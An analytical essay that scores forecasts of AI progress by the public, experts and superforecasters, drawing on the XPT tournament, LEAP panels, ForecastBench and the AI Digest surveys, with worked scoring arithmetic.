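### When the public expected human-level AI sooner

In GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe report a 2018 survey that asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using AI Impacts' method, the public gave a 50% chance by 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers surveyed in 2016.

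Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, found a smaller gap in the same direction. He put the same questions to 200 AI researchers, 101 roboticists and more than 500 readers of an article on The Conversation, a news website written by academics.

| | Readers | AI researchers | Roboticists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of human-level AI | 2026 | 2035 | 2033 |
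| 50% chance | 2039 | 2061 | 2065 |
| 90% chance | 2060 | 2109 | 2118 |
| Occupations at risk within two decades, out of 70 (average) | 36.5 | 31.1 | 29.0 |

Walsh's readers chose to take part, 85% had a degree, and they had just read about an AI that beat top poker players and about a study of the jobs that machines might take over. Zhang and Dafoe's sample is therefore much better evidence of how Americans in general would have answered.

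Researchers have since moved their forecast closer to the public's, from 2060 to 2047, but this doesn't show that the public was right. The 2028 deadline hasn't passed, so nobody can score the public's 54% forecast yet, and several signs suggest that people read the question loosely.

Zhang and Dafoe's respondents considered "almost all" tasks and a median human, whereas the researchers considered every task and had to assume that machines would also be cheaper. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Zhang accepted that this higher bar might explain some of the gap, but thought the gap was too large for it to explain all of it. She and Dafoe also cite a 2017 pilot survey, which they describe as using the researchers' definition, in which the public gave a 44% chance by 2027. But the definition they print for the pilot is looser than the researchers', since it asks only for "the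 intelligence of an average human being". Walsh offers better evidence that definitions don't explain the whole gap, because all his groups answered the same question and their forecasts still differed by more than twenty years. The question format can't explain the gap, because Zhang and Dafoe gave people fixed years, which usually produces later dates.

The answers also look like those of people without a firm view. The middle half of Zhang and Dafoe's sample gave anything from 30% to 70% for 2028. Someone who has no idea but must give rising numbers for 10, 20 and 50 years might well start near the middle and go up. The 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave nearly the same figures as the full sample for 2028 and 2038, so technical training made little difference.

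People can use these terms loosely. In *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, published after ChatGPT's release, the public's median estimates were two years until artificial general intelligence, five until human-level AI and five until superintelligence. Specialists often use the first two terms for the same thing, and the third for something far beyond both. People who distinguished human-level AI from superintelligence would be unlikely to expect both to take equally long.

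Even taken literally, the 2018 answers don't imply that the public expected the surge sooner than researchers did. A machine that can do almost all economically relevant tasks could presumably write a school essay, so a 54% chance of such a machine by 2028 implies at least a 54% chance of machine-written essays by then. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had already given such essays a 50% chance by 2026. Zhang and Dafoe's survey contains no public forecast for 2022 or 2023, because the earliest deadline it asked about was 2028.

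Other surveys of the public from the period are even less useful. In one listed by AI Impacts, 27% of Americans agreed and 49% disagreed that automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate, but the question set no deadline. Pew's late-2021 question about job losses among drivers assumed that driverless cars had become widespread. None of these surveys asked ordinary adults when a machine would write an essay, hold a conversation or produce a picture on request. They contain no public forecast to score, either of the product or of the abilities behind the surge. There is no evidence that the public foresaw the surge, or that it predicted it any worse than the experts did.

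### Why the order reversed

In 2017 and 2018 the public expected faster progress than researchers did, but in LEAP's first waves in 2025 it expected slower progress than experts in 71% of forecasts. Experts brought their forecast forward by 13 years between 2022 and 2023 alone. This can't account for the whole reversal, because their new date of 2047 is still two decades after the public's 2026.

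The questions changed more than the people answering them. Zhang and Dafoe asked how likely one enormous event was and gave no starting point. LEAP's questions are mostly about quantities, such as a benchmark score or a share of taxi rides, and respondents see the latest measured value first. Someone who vaguely believes that robots will soon do everything may still forecast only a little above 2% after seeing that 2% is the current figure. Pew's 2024 survey fits this explanation, because the public again expected more than the experts when asked a loosely worded question about whether AI would think for itself within 20 years.

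LEAP's question about AI's place among historic technologies doesn't fit this pattern. The question is very broad, yet the public expected less than the experts. Perhaps years of using chatbots have made AI seem more ordinary to the public, or LEAP's volunteers differ from the Americans whom Zhang and Dafoe surveyed. Asking a new sample of Americans the 2018 question in the same words would show whether the public's expectations have fallen.

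## Scoring the 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters

Before ChatGPT, the public and AI researchers mostly answered different questions, so nobody can rank them by their results. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) allows a fairer comparison of experts and superforecasters, because both groups forecast the same AI milestones. It ran from June to October 2022, ending about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first results, on 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025.

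### How the tournament worked

The institute wanted to know whether people who disagree about threats to humanity could persuade one another, and whether accurate short-term forecasters hold distinctive views about the long term. It recruited 169 people. Williams, in a post written with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, in another post in the series, swaps the two numbers, apparently by mistake. The experts' fields included nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change as well as AI, so the expert forecasts on AI probably come from a few dozen people.

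Participants first made forecasts alone. The institute then put them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Later it merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second round of debate, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. The teams wrote up the strongest argument for their median forecast and arguments for higher and lower ones. Participants could earn bonuses for giving persuasive reasons and for predicting what other participants would forecast.

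Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts and superforecasters did little to change each other's minds in four months of discussion. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. The lack of persuasion helps with scoring because it kept the two groups' forecasts distinct.

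The institute counts 172 questions in the tournament, while *The Returns to Science* counts 59, presumably because many questions had several deadlines. Most of the 172 concern 2030 or later, so the 38 with known outcomes are the short-term ones.

### Four AI outcomes

Three of the AI questions asked for the best score on a benchmark: MATH and MMLU, which Steinhardt's contest also used, and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. The fourth asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for high-school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

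| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

For the three benchmarks, the figures are presumably the probabilities each group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. A well-calibrated group's figures would average 50%. Both groups were below 50% on all three, so both underestimated the scores, and the superforecasters were further off.

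Minerva's jump to 50.3% on MATH came in the tournament's first month, so participants had most of the contest to take it into account. By December 2024, OpenAI's o1 model had an almost perfect score, according to *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026).

The Olympiad result was harder to predict. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) recounts that in 2023 no AI system could score a point at the Olympiad, so the superforecasters' 2.3% would still have looked sensible a year after the tournament. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together came within one point of gold. In July 2025, several AI systems reached gold level, about half of them with computer-checkable proofs and half with proofs in ordinary language. One of them, Gemini Deep Think, scored 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The experts' 8.6% was close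 to the 8% that one side of a private bet had settled on, as quoted in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

Because the Olympiad question has a plain yes-or-no outcome, its forecasts are the easiest to convert into log scores. The penalties are

−ln 0.023 = 3.77 for superforecasters and −ln 0.086 = 2.45 for experts.

On this question, someone who had no idea and said 50% would have received a log score penalty of only 0.69. The two groups' Brier scores, 0.95 and 0.84, are closer together than their log scores.

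### Why the groups tied overall

Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

The overall result is compatible with a clear expert lead on AI, because only four of the 38 questions were about AI. If the experts had beaten the superforecasters by one standard deviation on each of those four and tied on the rest, their overall lead would have been only 4/38, or 0.11 standard deviations.

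The experts also did worse than the superforecasters on some questions about climate technology, where both groups expected too much.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

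Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology. Perhaps specialists tend to be hopeful about their own field, and the AI experts happened to work in one that moved quickly. If so, their greater accuracy on AI is weak evidence of how well they would forecast in a period of slow progress.

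Another possibility is that expertise helps in some subjects but not others. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about world politics up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. AI could be a subject where specialist knowledge helps, though four questions are too few to establish that.

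The experts may also have been unusual in ways unrelated to expertise. 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, and members of that movement presumably expect advanced AI sooner than most people. A commenter on the institute's announcement also gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and suggests that the experts who joined at all were unusually open to strange ideas. So XPT's experts can't be treated as representative of AI researchers in general. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed that summer showed no sign of expecting a surge.

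### What the public's score measures

Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed college graduates, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States. They were probably the same several hundred people, recruited through Prolific, whom it also asked about extinction. They represent the public less well than LEAP's or Pew's samples do, because most adults in both countries have no degree.

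The graduates answered only some of the tournament's questions. Williams lists several about the distant future, such as the year of human extinction and the share of people who will live under autocracy in 2100. These distant-future questions can't have counted toward the accuracy score, which depends on the short-term ones.

The graduates scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant on accuracy. If participants' scores follow a bell curve, only about 3.4% of them, or five or six of the 169, were less accurate than the typical graduate.

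Part of that gap must come from a difference in effort. Tournament participants had four months, teammates and prizes, whereas the graduates filled in a survey that didn't ask for reasons. Some of the graduates' answers suggest haste. Their median date for human extinction was 2500, but their median for the number of people still to be born was 9 billion, which the world would reach in about 70 years at the present rate of about 130 million births a year. The tournament participants' medians were also hard to reconcile, though less so. At a constant birth rate, their extinction dates imply three to four times as many births as they forecast, compared with about seven times for the graduates.

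The more serious limitation is that the 1.82 figure combines all subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute reports how superforecasters and experts did on the AI questions but gives no AI figures for the graduates, so the published XPT results rank only the other two groups on AI.

The overall score can't fill the gap. Suppose that a tenth of the scored questions the graduates answered were about AI, and that on those they beat the median participant by a full standard deviation. They would still have finished at −1.82 if they averaged −2.13 on the rest:

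0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−2.13) ≈ −1.82.

That is plausible, because in 2018 Zhang and Dafoe found that Americans gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2026. Anyone who believed that in 2022 would have thought an AI likely to win a gold medal at a high-school contest by 2025. But the graduates might equally have done as badly on AI as on other topics. If their survey included any of the four AI questions, the institute could find out from answers it already has.

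### Simple rules and pooled forecasts on AI

Individual participants failed to beat "no change" and trend extrapolation over the 38 questions, but that result is weak evidence about AI forecasting. In the summer of 2022, a "no change" forecast would have kept the best MATH score at 50.3% and put the probability of an AI winning an Olympiad gold medal at zero. Because AI later reached that milestone, the forecast would have received an infinite penalty under log scoring.

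Trend extrapolation would have done better on MATH, though not at every date. The best score rose from 6.9% in August 2021 to 50.3% at the end of June 2022. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in about July 2023, when the actual best score was about 70%. This forecast would have been far too optimistic for 2023 but about right for the end of 2024. The Olympiad had no trend to extrapolate, because no system had yet scored a point.

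Pooling forecasts raised accuracy across the tournament, but on AI both groups erred in the same direction. On the Olympiad question, a simple average of the two groups' probabilities is 5.45%, which has a log penalty of 2.91. That is lower than the superforecasters' 3.77 but higher than the experts' 2.45. Leaving out the superforecasters would therefore have improved the Olympiad forecast, but on hydrogen prices it would have been better to leave out the experts, and nobody knew this in 2022.

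### How much evidence four AI questions provide

If the four AI outcomes were independent, multiplying the four ratios would show that the experts gave the combined result about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did, which would strongly favour the experts' forecasts.

But the outcomes are closely related, as AI benchmark results usually are. Under the formula for correlated questions, an average correlation of 0.5 reduces four questions to the equivalent of 1.6, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces them to about 1.2. Shrinking the evidence in proportion gives

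65^(1.6/4) ≈ 5 and 65^(1.2/4) ≈ 3.5.

If the four count as a single observation, the ratio falls to just under 3. Even that is probably generous to the experts, because the three benchmark figures use the score AI actually reached as the threshold, which always favours whoever forecast higher.

A ratio of 3 or 5 is still evidence about which group had the more accurate view of AI progress from 2022 to 2025. It is much weaker evidence of skill, since any group that tends to predict fast progress will do well whenever progress is fast.

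The best reply to the objection is that the same ranking has appeared elsewhere. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews forecasts of the following years and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, while experts did somewhat better. This test is not fully independent, because AI kept advancing quickly, which again favored forecasters who tended to expect fast progress. But by then forecasters had seen the earlier misses and could have adjusted for them.

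Steinhardt's contest adds less evidence than it seems to, and reviewers have drawn opposite conclusions from it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites it to argue that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. Sarma and colleagues cite it for the finding that machine learning researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters had not. The first claim seems to depend on Steinhardt's impression of his colleagues. The second probably depends on XPT, the source of his second-year figures for both groups, so treating it as separate support would count the same forecasts twice.

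### Accuracy and views on long-term risk

The median expert in the tournament gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 1%, according to the institute's announcement. The two groups disagreed most about AI. One argument for using the short-term results to choose between their forecasts is that people who underestimated AI's progress may also have underestimated its dangers.

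The institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The more accurate participants were neither more nor less worried than the others. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

A real link could still exist, because luck affects any score based on 38 questions and makes a correlation look smaller than it is. If r is the true correlation between skill and a person's risk estimate, and only a share k of the variation in scores comes from skill, the observed correlation will be about

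r√k.

With k at 0.25, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2. The score also combines questions on different subjects, and a good forecast of hydrogen prices is only weak evidence of good judgement about AI. A score based only on AI questions would be more relevant, but luck would affect it even more.

Participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The institute is testing whether this ability is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting. For now, it shows only that these people understood their fellow participants, which may be easier for someone whose own views are near the middle of the group.

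More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, their log penalties will be 4.61 and 2.41 respectively. If he doesn't, the penalties will be 0.01 and 0.09, giving the superforecasters a lead about a sixteenth the size of the experts' lead on the Olympiad question.

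## Scoring forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Unlike the XPT's published results on AI, LEAP includes forecasts from the public. Some of the LEAP questions that all three groups have answered since mid-2025 now have outcomes, but only the FrontierMath result is final. The figures in the table are medians.

| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters | Outcome so far | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
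| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 27% | 31% | Similar to experts | 40.7% | Experts and superforecasters |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | – | 14% | – | At least 33% | Not comparable |
| Longest software task done with 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probably superforecasters |
| Year AI does eight-hour tasks with 80% success | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 | Not reached by 8 May 2026 | Probably superforecasters |
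| Year AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2033 | 2030 | 2028 | Statistical tie in July 2026 | Superforecasters |
| AI helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027 | Similar to experts | 10% | Similar to experts | Solution in September 2026, but may resolve "no" | No clear difference |

### FrontierMath

LEAP's panellists made their FrontierMath forecasts in the summer of 2025, when the best score was 19%. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. The public's medians were 27%, 38% and 50%. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, which was already above the public's median forecast for the end of 2027.

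All three groups' forecasts were too low, the public's most of all. The result fell just inside the typical expert's range, which ended at 41.3%, but well above the top of the public's typical range, 35%. Under the scoring rule for quantiles, the experts' typical low, middle and high values receive a total penalty of 9.4, and the public's receive 16.3.

A simple trend line would have beaten both groups' forecasts. The best score had climbed from 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025, and a straight line through those points reaches about 34% at the end of 2025. Some panellists had expected progress to slow, arguing that the fastest gains were over or that too few worked solutions to such problems existed for AI to learn from. One mathematician on the panel doubted that language models would ever be good at advanced mathematics.

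The 2030 forecasts can't be scored yet, but the public's forecast of 50% already looks too low. AI had reached 41% by the end of 2025, up 22 points in eight months, and there were still five years left. The experts' forecast of 75% is harder to judge, because the last quarter of the problems needs a specialist in the relevant field. Only 23% of experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030.

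### Fifteen coding problems

LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems that its developers replace from time to time. In a survey held between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP's median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Its summary gives no median for the public or the superforecasters, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

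The experts' forecast did miss, but by less than it sounds. A reader pointed out under the institute's article that the set contained only 15 problems, so each was worth 6.7 points. When the panel answered, the top four models had solved one problem each, three different ones in total. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that no model had solved before. The experts had forecast about two solved problems for 2026 and five for 2030.

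The question also counts the best score on any version of the set, so a lucky result can't be undone by a later, worse one. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem. It will solve five or more out of 15 about 16% of the time. Over four sets of that size, the chance of reaching 33% at least once is

1 − 0.84⁴ ≈ 50%.

A forecaster who accurately predicted how good the models would be but ignored how many tries they would get would still have guessed too low. That can't explain the whole error, since the experts had allowed five years for a result that took weeks.

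### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for the AI's chance of success as tasks get longer. In simplified form, the curve is

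p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a human needs, h is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and b is how steeply success falls off. Setting p to 80% gives a task length of h × 4^(−1/b), which is always shorter than h. News reports often quote the 50% figure. LEAP asked about the stricter one.

When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

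The public's forecast is closest to the May figure, but the question is about the record at the end of December, and a record can only rise. Experts beat the public if the record ends above 3 hours 12 minutes, and superforecasters beat both if it ends above 3 hours 27 minutes. All three medians implied that task length would grow about threefold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts growth at about that rate before 2024 and at about tenfold a year recently. Starting from the May result, threefold annual growth would bring the record to about 6 hours by the end of the year, and tenfold growth would bring it to about 14.

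By December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They may succeed less than 80% of the time, but a final figure near 3 hours is still hard to believe.

The same arithmetic suggests that the forecasts for eight-hour tasks were too late. At threefold growth, AI would reach eight hours at 80% success around March 2027. At tenfold growth, it would have reached that level in October 2026. Superforecasters predicted 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. If growth continues at anything like these rates, the public's forecast will be a decade too late.

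If a forecast of very fast progress is right, METR's current tasks may not be able to confirm it. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the set as nearly saturated.

### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert said 10%, 20% and 60%. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, so the three groups' scores on this question would differ little whatever the outcome. The experts disagreed far more among themselves. For 2030, a quarter of them said 10% or less and another quarter said 50% or more.

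Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the prize problems and might do so within a year and a half. Reporters later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On the other side, one expert quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, as saying in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to any of the problems. A mathematician on the panel wrote that AI could apply known techniques but showed no sign of the creativity required.

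On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Hassabis had predicted roughly when the problem would be solved, though a rival company solved it. In November, mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem.

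So AI did what the question describes, more than a year before the first deadline. Whether the question resolves "yes" is another matter.

Under LEAP's rules, the answer is "no" unless there are credible reports from the Clay Institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, have found a solution. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains his reading of this rule: the Clay Institute recognises a solution only after it has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it.

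Write T for the date of publication, L for the time until the Clay Institute recognises the solution, and D for the deadline. The question then resolves "yes" only if

T + L ≤ D.

Since L is at least two years, only solutions published by the end of 2025, within four months of the survey, could count for the 2027 question. A solution published in September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028. The date may be later if the two years start when a journal publishes the proof rather than when OpenAI posted it.

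The Clay Institute could recognise the result before the 2030 deadline if it moves quickly. It took more than seven years to recognise the only earlier solution to a Millennium Prize problem, Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. A delay that long would push recognition of the Navier–Stokes result to late 2033, and both the 2027 and 2030 questions would resolve "no" even though AI had solved the problem in 2026.

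The rules can also be read another way, because they require a report that someone has found a solution and don't mention the award of the prize. If the Clay Institute announced before the end of 2027 that it considered the problem solved, the Forecasting Research Institute could reasonably resolve the question "yes" before the prize was awarded. The choice between the two readings reverses the forecasters' ranking by Brier score.

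| Forecast for the end of 2027 | If it resolves "no" | If it resolves "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (Mayland) | 0.0004 | 0.960 |
| 10% (median expert) | 0.010 | 0.810 |
| 44.5% (a tenth of experts went higher) | 0.198 | 0.308 |

Mayland's 2% reflected the two-year rule far more than any doubt about AI. His forecast for 2030 was 40%, twice the panel's median. Under the first reading, he gets an almost perfect score for 2027 because he read the question's rules carefully. But anyone who took the 2% as his view of what AI could do by 2027 would have been badly misled.

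The panel's own numbers have the same ambiguity. A 20% forecast could come from someone who saw a 40% chance of a solution in time for 2030 and a 50% chance that the Clay Institute would finish its work by then, or from someone who saw a 20% chance of a solution and was certain that recognition would follow.

The 10% for 2027 is easier to interpret. Someone who applied the two-year rule strictly should have said close to zero, as Mayland did. The median expert probably either overlooked the rule or expected an announcement to be enough, so the 10% mostly reflects a view of what AI could do in mathematics. All three groups' answers were much too low as forecasts of what AI would achieve, but they will all get good scores if the question resolves "no".

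Authorship could also complicate the scoring. If people solve a problem with AI assistance, LEAP requires most of a panel of five mathematicians to agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have come about without AI. Live Science reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up a method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster and Alpöge have since released a proof that needs no outside force, and they also used AI heavily. The dispute is therefore about who deserves credit, and it hardly threatens the conclusion that AI helped.

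Metaculus (2024) asks when an AI working independently will solve one of the problems and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. The same achievement would count sooner under this question because it requires no two-year wait, although "independently" is a stricter condition than LEAP's. In February 2025 the median forecast was December 2033, with a 39% chance before 2030. The 14 forecasters are too few to represent any group, but they also expected to wait much longer.

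### Superforecasters on being overtaken

LEAP participants also predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, the test on which Karger and colleagues had found superforecasters ahead of every AI model in 2024. In results published in February 2026, the median prediction was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

Good Judgment Inc., which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the headline that superforecasters were the most "bullish" group. According to its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), many wrote that they expected an early AI win because of how the test works. The human score comes from a single round in 2024, while AI systems answer new questions every two weeks, so the organisers have to adjust statistically for differences in difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sport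 or share prices, where quick access to data helps. With so many AI entries, one may also beat the human score by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 64%.

These criticisms of the test are fair, but they don't make the forecast wrong. The question was when AI would beat the benchmark, and a forecaster who notices that the benchmark favours AI should predict an earlier date.

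At first, the results supported Good Judgment's caution. On "market" questions, which come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) gives Brier scores of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI. In March, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary ranking, but by April three of them had fallen back as more questions resolved.

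By July, several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above superforecasters on market questions, the first named system to do so. On the preliminary ranking, which covers only questions generated from published data, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. That many are hard to attribute to luck, although entries built on the same models will be lucky or unlucky together.

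The institute calls this parity, not a lead. It warns that comparisons with a 2024 score become less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that many market questions are easy to answer from records, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. A more serious complaint is that AI systems may copy the market price, which they see for these questions. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, matched the prices almost perfectly. *The copier line* tested how much forecasters improve on the market price. Of 527 entrants, 442 scored worse than the price they had seen, and none was demonstrably better. A tie between AI and superforecasters on market questions could therefore just mean that both stay close to a good price.

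Metaculus offers a cleaner comparison because teams of ten professional forecasters and ten bots answer the same questions in the same season. Its *FutureEval Spring results* reports that the professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 1.25 in spring 2026, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Their lead was 0.26 that summer, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). The professionals have come out ahead every time, but their two most recent leads are too small to mean much.

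Rankings in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, are harder to interpret because most entrants answer too few questions to compete. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes a bot built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet that came 33rd of 1,130 people in the spring, in the top 3%, but it was also 33rd of the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. Better systems ranked much higher. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports an AI in third place in what was then the most recent Cup, and AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AI systems took first and second in September 2026.

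Together, these results indicate that AI matched the best human forecasters in 2026, though not necessarily at predicting AI milestones. The superforecasters' forecast of 2028 was the closest of the three dates, but it was probably still too late.

### The AI Digest surveys

Another group's forecasts for 2025 were more accurate than those of LEAP's panel. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people, mostly readers of its newsletter and followers on X. They don't fit any of the three groups in this comparison. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that the result would be extremely bad. AI Digest did not survey a sample of the general public.

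| Measure | Value shown or known at the time | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
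| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI judges that the median forecast was about right on benchmarks, apart from Cybench. That is a little generous, because Epoch AI later corrected the OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6%, which means the median was almost 13 points too low rather than close. The forecasters were too low on four benchmarks and too high on one, but two of the four underestimates were tiny.

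The FrontierMath forecast was also partly lucky. Some people answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, when the best score was 2%, and others answered afterwards. The first group's median was about 30% too low and the second's was about 10% too high. The 24% in the table was OpenAI's own figure, and Epoch AI later measured o3 at just under 19%. LEAP's panellists started from Epoch AI's figure, so some of AI Digest's advantage came from starting five points higher. AI Digest's respondents expected a gain of 16 points, compared with 12 for LEAP's experts.

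On revenue, the forecasters were too low by almost half. Part of the error was in the starting figure, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. If the forecasters had expected the same growth from there, they would have said

6.4 × (16 / 4.7) ≈ $22 billion,

which accounts for about 40% of the gap. For the rest, revenue simply grew faster than they thought possible, nearly fivefold in a year.

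By contrast, they overestimated how much public concern would grow. They expected the share of Americans who named technology as the country's most important problem to more than quadruple, but it rose by less than 50%. They seem to have assumed that other people would soon be as absorbed in AI as they were.

They did no better than a coin toss on whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Their average Brier score is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time. Three related decisions by one company are a very small test, though.

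About a third of respondents also gave ranges they thought 80% likely to contain the result. Between 70% and 87% of the ranges for the benchmarks contained it, which is decent calibration, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did.

Accurate forecasts for 2025 are weak evidence of who is right about the long run. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks only as well as those who expected it later. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that the first group's accuracy would, on a naive reading, mean that the world is on track for human-level AI by 2030. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, two well-known forecasters, disagree about dates largely because they disagree about how much benchmarks matter, which benchmark scores can't resolve.

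AI Digest and the AI Futures Project collected forecasts for 2026 until 25 January. They again asked about benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, and also about how much AI speeds up people's work. The year-end figures will show whether the forecasters corrected for their earlier errors on revenue and public concern.

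## Setting adoption forecasts against measured use
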